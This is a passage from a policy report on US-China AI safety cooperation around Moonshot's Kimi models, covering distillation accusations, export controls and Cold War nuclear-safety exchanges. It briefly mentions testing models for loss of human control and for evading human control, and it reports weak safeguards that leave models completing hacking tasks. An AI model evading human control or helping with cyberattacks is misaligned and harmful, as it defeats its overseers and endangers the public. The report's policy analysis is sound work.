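How much this matters for Moonshot depends on what it promises. If it promises not to publish a model above some level of hacking ability, anyone can download the next Kimi and test its hacking ability, though they would discover a violation too late to recall the files. If it promises not to train such a model, or not to give one privately to the Chinese military, outsiders would need access to its computers and staff to check. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, so some of their promises would be harder for outsiders to check than Moonshot's.

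American companies' commitments are also mostly voluntary, and Alex Colville of China Media Project notes that many frontier companies have abandoned the ones they made at international summits. In June 2026 Amodei described the laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. He called for binding rules modelled on aviation, which would require frontier models to undergo technical testing. Without such rules, an American company that openly drops a voluntary promise risks little more than bad publicity.

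Some insiders don't trust the American companies either. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a resignation message in September that neither company was acting responsibly (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). This is one researcher's judgement, but Coxon's freedom to publish it reflects a difference between the countries. In the United States, former employees, journalists and courts can expose a broken promise or challenge a government order. A Moonshot researcher who publicly accused the company, and by implication its regulators, would probably take a much greater risk.

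Voluntary promises are therefore open to doubt in both countries, though state interference is a greater concern in China. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes, similar to the supervisors who work inside some banks, could settle many of the same questions at Moonshot. But they would need Beijing's permission to enter and to report their findings.

The argument most weakens the case for a pacing agreement, because training happens out of sight and a developer that cheated undetected could gain a great deal. It also weakens the case for public commitments, except those about published weights. Consultation and the exchange of methods don't depend on Moonshot keeping its word. Pre-release testing is a way of checking, as long as testers can confirm that the company releases the model they examined.

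### Inclusion could strengthen an authoritarian government

The same critics also fear giving China a say in the world's norms for AI. De La Bruyère and Picarsic expect Beijing to shape those norms in ways that favour its own companies and permit its human rights abuses. They want "democratic, market actors" to decide the norms instead.

Anthropic makes the fullest case about political control. In the past, a dictatorship needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which limited how much control it could exert. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and communications surveillance on a large scale, and exports of the same technology that have helped autocrats elsewhere.

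Colville is concerned about the motives behind Beijing's diplomacy. In 2017, China's cabinet published the country's first comprehensive AI plan, which listed international standing first among the benefits, ahead of security and growth. An official commentary on a later safety framework said the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand globally. The regulator behind much of this work, the CAC, sits directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Beijing's sincerity about catastrophic risks remains disputed, but even a sincere government can use safety talks to gain prestige.

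China could weaken common rules without rejecting them. Suppose negotiators were drafting a list of harms that every developer must test for, and the list needed unanimous agreement. China could ask to include threats to national unity. Democratic governments would refuse, and the two sides might settle on letting each country define harmful content for itself. The final text would then appear to endorse Chinese censorship as a form of AI safety. Negotiators could reduce this danger by limiting the list to hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, which testers can measure without deciding which political opinions are acceptable.

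Chinese developers, however, would have little reason to follow rules written without China. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. Dong complains that Washington's safety terms, such as "frontier threshold", have also served as industrial policy that protects American firms. Bessent gave that suspicion some support in May, when he said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

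If a club of democracies agreed on a strict limit for downloadable models and Moonshot released a model that exceeded it, criminals inside those democracies could use that model the same day. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* concludes that governance of such large risks must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a UN process on verification and a body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. That would give China a large role, which de La Bruyère and Picarsic would presumably want to avoid.

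Both sides exaggerate how stark the choice is. China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and already speaks there on AI, so keeping Moonshot out of a testing programme would barely reduce Beijing's standing. Colville is sceptical, but he writes that China "has to be at the table" and objects only to putting it at the head. Democracies could also agree on standards first and then invite Chinese developers to meet them, which would give Beijing less chance to weaken the standards. They would still have to give China a reason to accept rules it did not help write.

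Unusually, this argument is stronger against consultation than against some of the more demanding forms of inclusion, because a prominent hearing gives prestige to a Chinese company or official without requiring anything in return. It also applies to common texts and binding limits if China helps draft them. It is much weaker against technical testing, where Moonshot would hand over a model and receive a list of faults, and it barely applies to a private exchange of safety methods.

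### An American lead is the best protection

Bessent, who helps lead the Trump administration's AI policy, told the Economic Club of New York in June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he ranked this above concerns about safety or job losses. By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly claimed the leading nation "wins".

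Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028, so that they can prepare for each new ability before China has it. It also expects a large lead to make talks with Chinese experts more productive. It fears that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models without proper precautions.

Anthropic's best evidence is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break into critical American systems.

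Most estimates of the current lead fall well short of what Anthropic wants. *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting by the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites an unnamed Anthropic executive who put Claude 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese competitors in July. After K3's launch, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the model-ranking platform Arena, thought the gap with open models might have narrowed to two or three months, from six to nine.

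Later estimates of how far Chinese models lag vary as much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hurt Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model. K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

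These estimates compare different models on different tests, so they can't show whether the lead is growing. Only the largest reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range. Anthropic expects the gap to widen because of computing power, citing an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) said the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap is access to advanced chips and the tools to make them. The gap may widen, but a larger lead in 2028 would not protect against the Kimi models that people can download now.

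A lead also protects people only if someone uses the extra time, as Firefox's developers did. American companies can be ahead of China and still race each other. Thorbecke thinks the strongest pressure on Silicon Valley's companies comes from one another, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the summer's most serious incidents without any Chinese involvement. If American companies respond to every Chinese advance by speeding up, they will never use their lead to make AI safer.

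Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but asks how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why anyone should assume the United States could control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Amodei has conceded part of this. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him, and then named AI companies as the next tier of risk.

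China would also react to an American attempt to get far ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and wreck progress towards global safety rules. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, adds that if each side treats the other's every advance as its own loss, cooperation becomes politically hardest when they need it most. Both are predictions, as is Anthropic's claim that a big American lead would make Beijing easier to deal with.

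Bessent says that China is willing to discuss AI only because the United States is ahead. Stoica estimates that K3 cut that lead sharply in July 2026, but Xi still agreed in September to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts. This doesn't refute Bessent, because the United States was still ahead, but it shows that a smaller lead did not end Beijing's interest in talking.

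Bessent doesn't conclude that the United States should refuse to cooperate, either. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he backs the incident channel. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that making AI safer doesn't require the United States to trust China, share its best models or slow down.

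If accepted, the argument rules out a pacing agreement that would make the United States lose its lead, and it is a reason to be careful about sharing methods that save computing power. It doesn't rule out consultation, public commitments, pre-release testing or even some binding limits, because a cap on the hacking ability of downloadable models would barely affect American companies with closed models.

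## How have the accusations against Moonshot affected cooperation?

In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic and of obtaining chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. They threatened sanctions but don't appear to have imposed any by early December, and the US and Chinese governments kept talking about AI. The dispute has still made Moonshot a risky partner, because sanctions could suddenly make an American company's work with it illegal.

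### From complaint to threat

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. Just Security reports that Google had seen similar attempts to extract data from its Gemini models.

The White House took up the complaint in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, criticised Chinese distillation in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable ordering a worldwide diplomatic push on the subject. Chiacu reports that Reuters saw the cable, which named Moonshot.

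After K3's launch on 16 July, the administration singled out Moonshot. Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 and had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and designations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, "will be on the table". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told The Information that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. An administration official said talks about adding Moonshot to the list were preliminary.

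Kratsios called distillation vital to open innovation when developers use it legitimately to make smaller, more efficient models, but he objected to large, covert campaigns. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration treats distillation as theft when companies use fraudulent accounts, evade access controls or break an American developer's terms on an industrial scale.

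Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, and rejected the idea that distillation explained its performance. This reported denial leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce went further on 27 July, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and cited American multinationals that call distillation a widely used technique. The ministry was both denying the charge and defending the practice. Those positions are compatible if Moonshot distilled American models in ways the ministry considers normal,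 but defending distillation does not help show that the charge is false.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Kratsios published no evidence for his claims, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* points out. Moonshot's best defence is that only 37 days passed between the releases of Fable 5 and K3, which the company calls too short to train a leading model, according to the blogger ignacyr in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper*. Fable was also unavailable for part of that time, because the US government had made Anthropic withdraw it over security concerns.

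The dates matter because distillation helps mostly at an early stage of post-training, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A developer collects on the order of a million prompts, gets a stronger model to answer each one, preferably with its reasoning, and trains its own model to predict those answers token by token. Much work follows, including filtering more data and extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot would have needed Fable 5's answers before most of that work, so Lambert concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3.

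Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because this would cost too much and help too little. The most capable model is not always the best teacher either. Developers of fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models and have often gotten better results from a smaller one.

This reasoning is based on how developers usually work, not on Moonshot's records. Moonshot could have collected some Fable answers quickly and added them late in training, but that would hardly explain why K3 is so capable in general.

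The timing also rules out copying only for Fable 5, since earlier Claude models had been available for much longer. Lambert accepts that Chinese developers get around the limits on American models to extract their reasoning, and thinks this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. That behavior suggests that the training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how much it helped.

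The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a circumstantial argument for distillation. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. This fits K3's hacking scores, but K3 also lagged in mathematics, which those filters shouldn't affect. K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot spent less effort on it.

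### The September advisory

The US government made a more detailed case on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of a widespread distillation campaign since at least mid-2025, using Fable 5 to train K3 and GPT-4o to train K2. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* puts the total at 18 American models. Lambert's objection about timing does not apply to K2, which came out more than a year after GPT-4o.

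The agencies described how the companies allegedly hid their requests. Some requests went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that offer cheap access to American models and make users hard to trace. Others came from groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. MiniMax reportedly switched its campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that a developer can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, even if using them takes much longer.

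Moonshot probably trained on answers from American models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic and three government agencies accuse it of doing so, and Lambert, who rejects the claim about Fable, still assumes that Chinese developers do this. Outsiders would need account records or Moonshot's training data to confirm the scale. The agencies' broader claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", is more doubtful. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers get more of their models' ability from reinforcement learning. How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects how long American developers could slow down alone without losing their lead.

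The agencies were also cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes this awareness from government direction, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented even awareness as an inference. An American negotiator could reasonably ask Beijing to stop the practice, but the advisory does not establish that Beijing organised it.

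The agencies advised American developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, which could interfere with safety testing. Developers are supposed to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but they can only tell those they recognise. A Chinese institute that sends a Claude model thousands of test questions may look much like a distiller. If Anthropic secretly weakened the answers, the institute would publish wrong results, and neither side would know why they disagreed.

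Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety concern because copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. K3's weak safeguards in the UK AISI and CAISI tests are consistent with this, but Moonshot could have added stronger ones whatever it trained on.

### The chips in Thailand

Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not say that Moonshot had trained K3 on them. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese firms, so his claim would matter even if Moonshot had never copied an American model.

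If a supplier sold Blackwell servers to Moonshot without a licence, the sale probably broke export rules. Renting computing power from a foreign data centre was harder to punish. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). If Moonshot only rented chips in Thailand, it may therefore not have broken any export rule. Kratsios published nothing that shows who owned the servers or what the contract allowed.

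In November the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires a licence to ship such chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

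The accusations affected Moonshot within days. It scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal shows that Moonshot was looking for Blackwell chips elsewhere in South-East Asia, which makes the claim about Thailand more plausible, but it doesn't show that Moonshot used any there.

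The new rule could also make one safety problem worse. If Moonshot can't rent more chips abroad, it has a stronger reason to publish its weights and let other companies run Kimi.

### Who gains from keeping Kimi out?

American companies disagree about Kimi, largely because of their commercial interests. CTV News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models, arguing that these could undermine their business models. David Sacks replied that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop".

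OpenAI soon looked less committed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 22 July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems. A group of 179 AI companies then wrote to officials asking them not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

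Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. Just Security argues that such policies would remove Anthropic's main open-source competitors while leaving American open models alone. Anthropic stands to gain, but it may also be right that Moonshot copied its models. The signatories have interests too, since many start-ups save money by building on free Chinese models.

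Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called open models like Kimi "excellent" and argued that shutting China out would only push it to build its own technology. Nvidia profits when more companies run open models on its chips, and it would lose customers to a wholly Chinese alternative. Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

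The split was clearest in late August, when Reuters reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing whether to host K3 on their cloud services. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled how to divide the money, who could see the data or how to audit usage. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic, which had accused Moonshot, so a deal could have let them earn money from both companies.

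VOA (2026) reported concerns that American cloud companies would give a worldwide sales channel, computing power and income to a Chinese developer under official scrutiny. These concerns are reasonable, but hosting could also make K3 safer to use. Most companies would struggle to run such a large model themselves, and those that used a cloud version would be subject to the host's safeguards. The host could also refuse to offer a new Kimi model until testers had examined it. None of the three appears to have announced a deal.

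### What a blacklisting would do to safety work

An Entity List designation mainly restricts what people can send to a company. Suppliers would need a licence to provide Moonshot with goods, software or unpublished technical information covered by US export rules. A listing would not by itself stop Americans from receiving a model Moonshot had published. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. That is broader than the formal rule, although cautious companies might well stop using Kimi. Just Security calls it "puzzling" to use export controls against something Americans import.

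Treasury sanctions could go much further. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot completely, Americans would generally need permission to pay it, invest in it or provide it with services. Officials have also discussed declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which could let them restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese AI models in general.

| Form of cooperation | If Moonshot were on the Entity List | If the Treasury blocked Moonshot |
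|---|---|---|
| Testing published weights | Testers could still download and examine them | Government testers could probably continue, but private American testers might need permission |
| Pre-release testing | Testers could receive the model but might need a licence to send back unpublished technical findings | Private American testers would need permission |
| Joint research | Published work could continue, but sharing unpublished code or methods could need a licence | American researchers would need permission for most joint projects |
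| Membership of an industry body | Moonshot could join, but private technical discussions could need a licence | An American-run body would need permission to take its fees or provide it with services |

UK AISI would have more freedom than an American tester, but it would still have to check whether anything it sent to Moonshot contained American technology covered by the rules.

Putting a company on the US Entity List can disrupt technical cooperation without forbidding it. After the United States listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American engineers held back in standards groups that included Huawei because they were unsure what they could legally discuss. In June 2020, the Commerce Department issued a rule that let them share certain technology for standards work. If Washington ever lists Moonshot, it could issue a similar exception for safety testing at the same time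 and avoid a year of confusion.

### Regulating Chinese models instead of banning them

Just Security proposes testing every highly capable model, Chinese or American, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model would have to pass before its developer could offer it on the American market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already requires foreign developers to pass its own checks before they offer a model to the Chinese public.

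The plan would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate, because the company has American customers and wants more. It would not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of a model that failed the testing, though the risk of losing American customers might discourage it. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually do the testing, so that other governments could rely on the same results.

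Just Security recommends that an American company take the theft allegations to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. The advantage is that Anthropic would have to present evidence and Moonshot could answer it. But in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the commission's power covers physical goods, not digital transmissions. The commission may therefore be unable to block a model that people download, and Anthropic might have to sue in an ordinary court instead.

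It still makes sense to treat copying and safety as separate problems, because whether a model was copied doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. If the US government used safety tests to punish copying, Chinese developers would have good reason to distrust the results.

### Did the dispute derail the talks?

In July the analyst Paul Triolo warned that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to Chinese models in retaliation. Such limits would have made outside testing harder, because UK AISI and CAISI would have needed permission to test a model that only Chinese customers could use.

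Talks between the US and China on AI have continued despite the accusations. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures but also called for more dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi met in September and agreed to a regular AI dialogue, two weeks after the advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. In November, Washington issued the remote-access rule as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

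Triolo could still be right, because he was worried about what would happen if Washington punished Chinese companies, and it has mostly held back. One reason may be a wish to protect relations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had delayed blacklisting the companies to avoid friction with Beijing. An interagency committee had approved the listings the year before, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026). The reports name DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, but not Moonshot.

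Testing also continued, with UK AISI and CAISI publishing their assessment of K3 the day after Kratsios made his accusations. It is harder to tell whether the dispute has prevented private cooperation, because there is no public sign that Moonshot and any American developer had planned joint safety work.

As of early December, Moonshot does not appear to be on the Entity List or under Treasury sanctions, and BIS has not announced any finding from its investigation. The September advisory has no legal force of its own. Americans can still download Kimi and pay Moonshot to use it. The company remains subject to the chip restrictions that apply to Chinese developers generally.

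## What have earlier dialogues with China and other rivals achieved?

Rival governments have helped each other make dangerous technology safer, even during the Cold War. The exchanges that changed something were mostly narrow and technical, and the people involved could often see the results. AI dialogues with China since 2023 have mainly produced statements of principle that nobody can check. None has produced an international agreement that clearly led a Chinese company to change how it trains or releases a model.

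We can compare the earlier dialogues by asking who took part in each, what they agreed, whether anyone could check compliance, and what changed afterwards.

### Nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries, where a rogue officer or a thief might have got hold of one.

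American officials also had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons, since a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed Americans and started a war that neither government wanted. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* recounts that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks in the early 1960s. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons.

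Americans couldn't inspect Soviet warheads to see how the Soviets used the lock designs, if at all. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is unclear how much American help contributed to them. The United States could accept that uncertainty because it gave up very little by sharing the designs and would have been no worse off if the Soviets had ignored them.

More elaborate safety devices were harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared how the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that success depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Specialists can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but to share a complex one they have to work closely together, which risks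 exposing each side's secrets.

China also asked for the locks. Its specialists raised the subject with Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, when he visited their test site as a private citizen. Agnew supported the idea but could not persuade the US government, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, a later director of Los Alamos, suspected by 1994 that China might have got help from Russia instead.

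RAND thinks a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing with both China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that giving Pakistan better control over its nuclear weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to readiness, which could have increased the overall risk of nuclear war.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, so the scientists did not have to trust each other's figures. The experiment helped the two governments settle how to verify the limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

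### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could order people to lock them, but private companies develop AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. To give Beijing a method for making models safer, Washington would probably have to get it from a company such as Anthropic, and Beijing would then have to persuade or order Moonshot to use it.

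Software is also easy to copy, while a lock on a warhead only has to protect that warhead. Criminals who download Kimi can remove its safeguards and have a motive to do so, unlike the soldiers guarding a warhead. Researchers have discussed "Permissive Action Links for AI", but the idea suits closed models better because their developers still control the machines the models run on.

The hardest difference to deal with is that AI safety research can also improve a model, whereas a better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works by examining its internal calculations. Its main purpose is to help people judge whether a model is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs would be especially useful to a company short of chips, like Moonshot.

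The Carnegie Endowment sees a similar problem with tests, since working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. It still considers technical talks "delicate but doable" and would like the United States and China to share approaches to testing whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Following the example of the nuclear locks, the two countries could explain what kinds of failure to look for while withholding the tests themselves.

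### A nuclear exchange that theft accusations ended

The closest parallel to the dispute over Kimi may be an exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. In July 1994 the State Department approved scientific contacts between three American weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, and their Chinese counterparts. The main Chinese partner was to be the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons.

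Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and work up to weapons safety, but officials in Washington, worried about espionage, limited the programme to safeguarding nuclear material and stopping the spread of weapons. An oversight group from six parts of the government supervised the scientists. As the programme grew more formal and brought in civilian institutes, the Americans lost the close ties they had formed with Chinese weapons scientists.

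It still produced practical work. In June 1998, specialists from both countries spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and track nuclear material. The visits also gave Americans an unprecedented view of China's weapons laboratories, but not a complete one. The week Hecker visited CAEP in October 1994, it carried out a nuclear test at a distant site, and he learned of it only later. Similarly, AI experts who visit Moonshot may learn a good deal about how the company works without finding out what it is training.

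The exchange collapsed in 1999. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, and newspapers reported a breach at Los Alamos. Members of Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years.

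A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more careful. It agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But it judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel noted that contacts between the laboratories could have value for safety and recommended assessing them separately. Hecker says Washington ignored this advice.

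The accusations against Moonshot raise the same problem, because evidence of some copying would not show that most of Kimi's ability came from copying. The political outcome has been different so far, because Washington and Beijing have kept talking about AI.

The nuclear exchange was much harder to restart than to stop. In 2004 CAEP was interested in resuming work with the American laboratories, but a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. The American official responsible could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Qian did not give way, in part because the Cox report had also humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose families seemed to believe that they had stolen their achievements. CAEP mostly stayed uninvolved.

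Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutions did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved physical security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. Hecker does not know how much of the improved security practice reached China's weapons complex, because the Americans had lost contact with it.

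Hecker helped create the exchange and ran one of the laboratories that the scandal damaged, so he is not a neutral judge of the exchange's value. But his account also includes evidence against it, since he believes that Chinese visitors were mainly interested in how American laboratories trained people and organised research, which would be useful for much longer than any single secret. If he is right, rules against sharing classified information did not protect everything of value. A Moonshot engineer could learn something similar from a month inside Anthropic without seeing any code.

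Unofficial contacts lasted longer. John Lewis, a political scientist at Stanford, continued to meet members of China's nuclear organisations after the Cox report. Talks like these, between experts without official authority, are often called Track 2 dialogue, or Track 1.5 when officials join in. In July 2026 NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, held a Track 2 meeting near Beijing, at a training centre that the American and Chinese governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI says that competition between the countries has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

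### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some Conservative politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China sent a vice minister and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, more than two dozen other countries and the European Union.

The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote their statement that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature". But the declaration committed nobody to a particular test or limit, so there was little compliance to check. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China,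 agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

At the Bletchley summit, Britain included China in a statement of concern but not in the practical work on testing. This limited what China could learn and what others could ask of it. The summit did bring Beijing into the discussion of AI safety. Singer notes that China often praises Bletchley and treats it as a complement to its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which it had launched two weeks before signing the statement.

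At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to decide what level of danger would be unacceptable and what they would do if a model reached it, and to publish their policies before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the summit. Singer reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies in the lead-up to the summit, and he doubts that lack of interest was the only reason they didn't sign. They may have had too little time. A Chinese company would probably want to know what its government thought before signing a text drafted by Britain and South Korea.

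Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a policy. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published one in February 2025, around the deadline, which suggests that the promise had some effect. It is much harder to tell whether any of them has since withheld or changed a model because of the promise. Zhipu does not appear to have published a comparable policy by the deadline. Two years after it signed, its GLM-5.2 still did not refuse CAISI's neutrally worded hacking tasks.

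The Seoul commitments may have had more influence on Chinese companies that did not sign them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own pledge, and parts of it used the same wording as the Seoul commitments. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the pledge, and sees a familiar pattern in which China gives an international idea a Chinese origin before adopting it. But the Chinese pledge left out red lines, the part of the Seoul commitments most likely to stop a company from releasing a model.

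### Geneva and Lima

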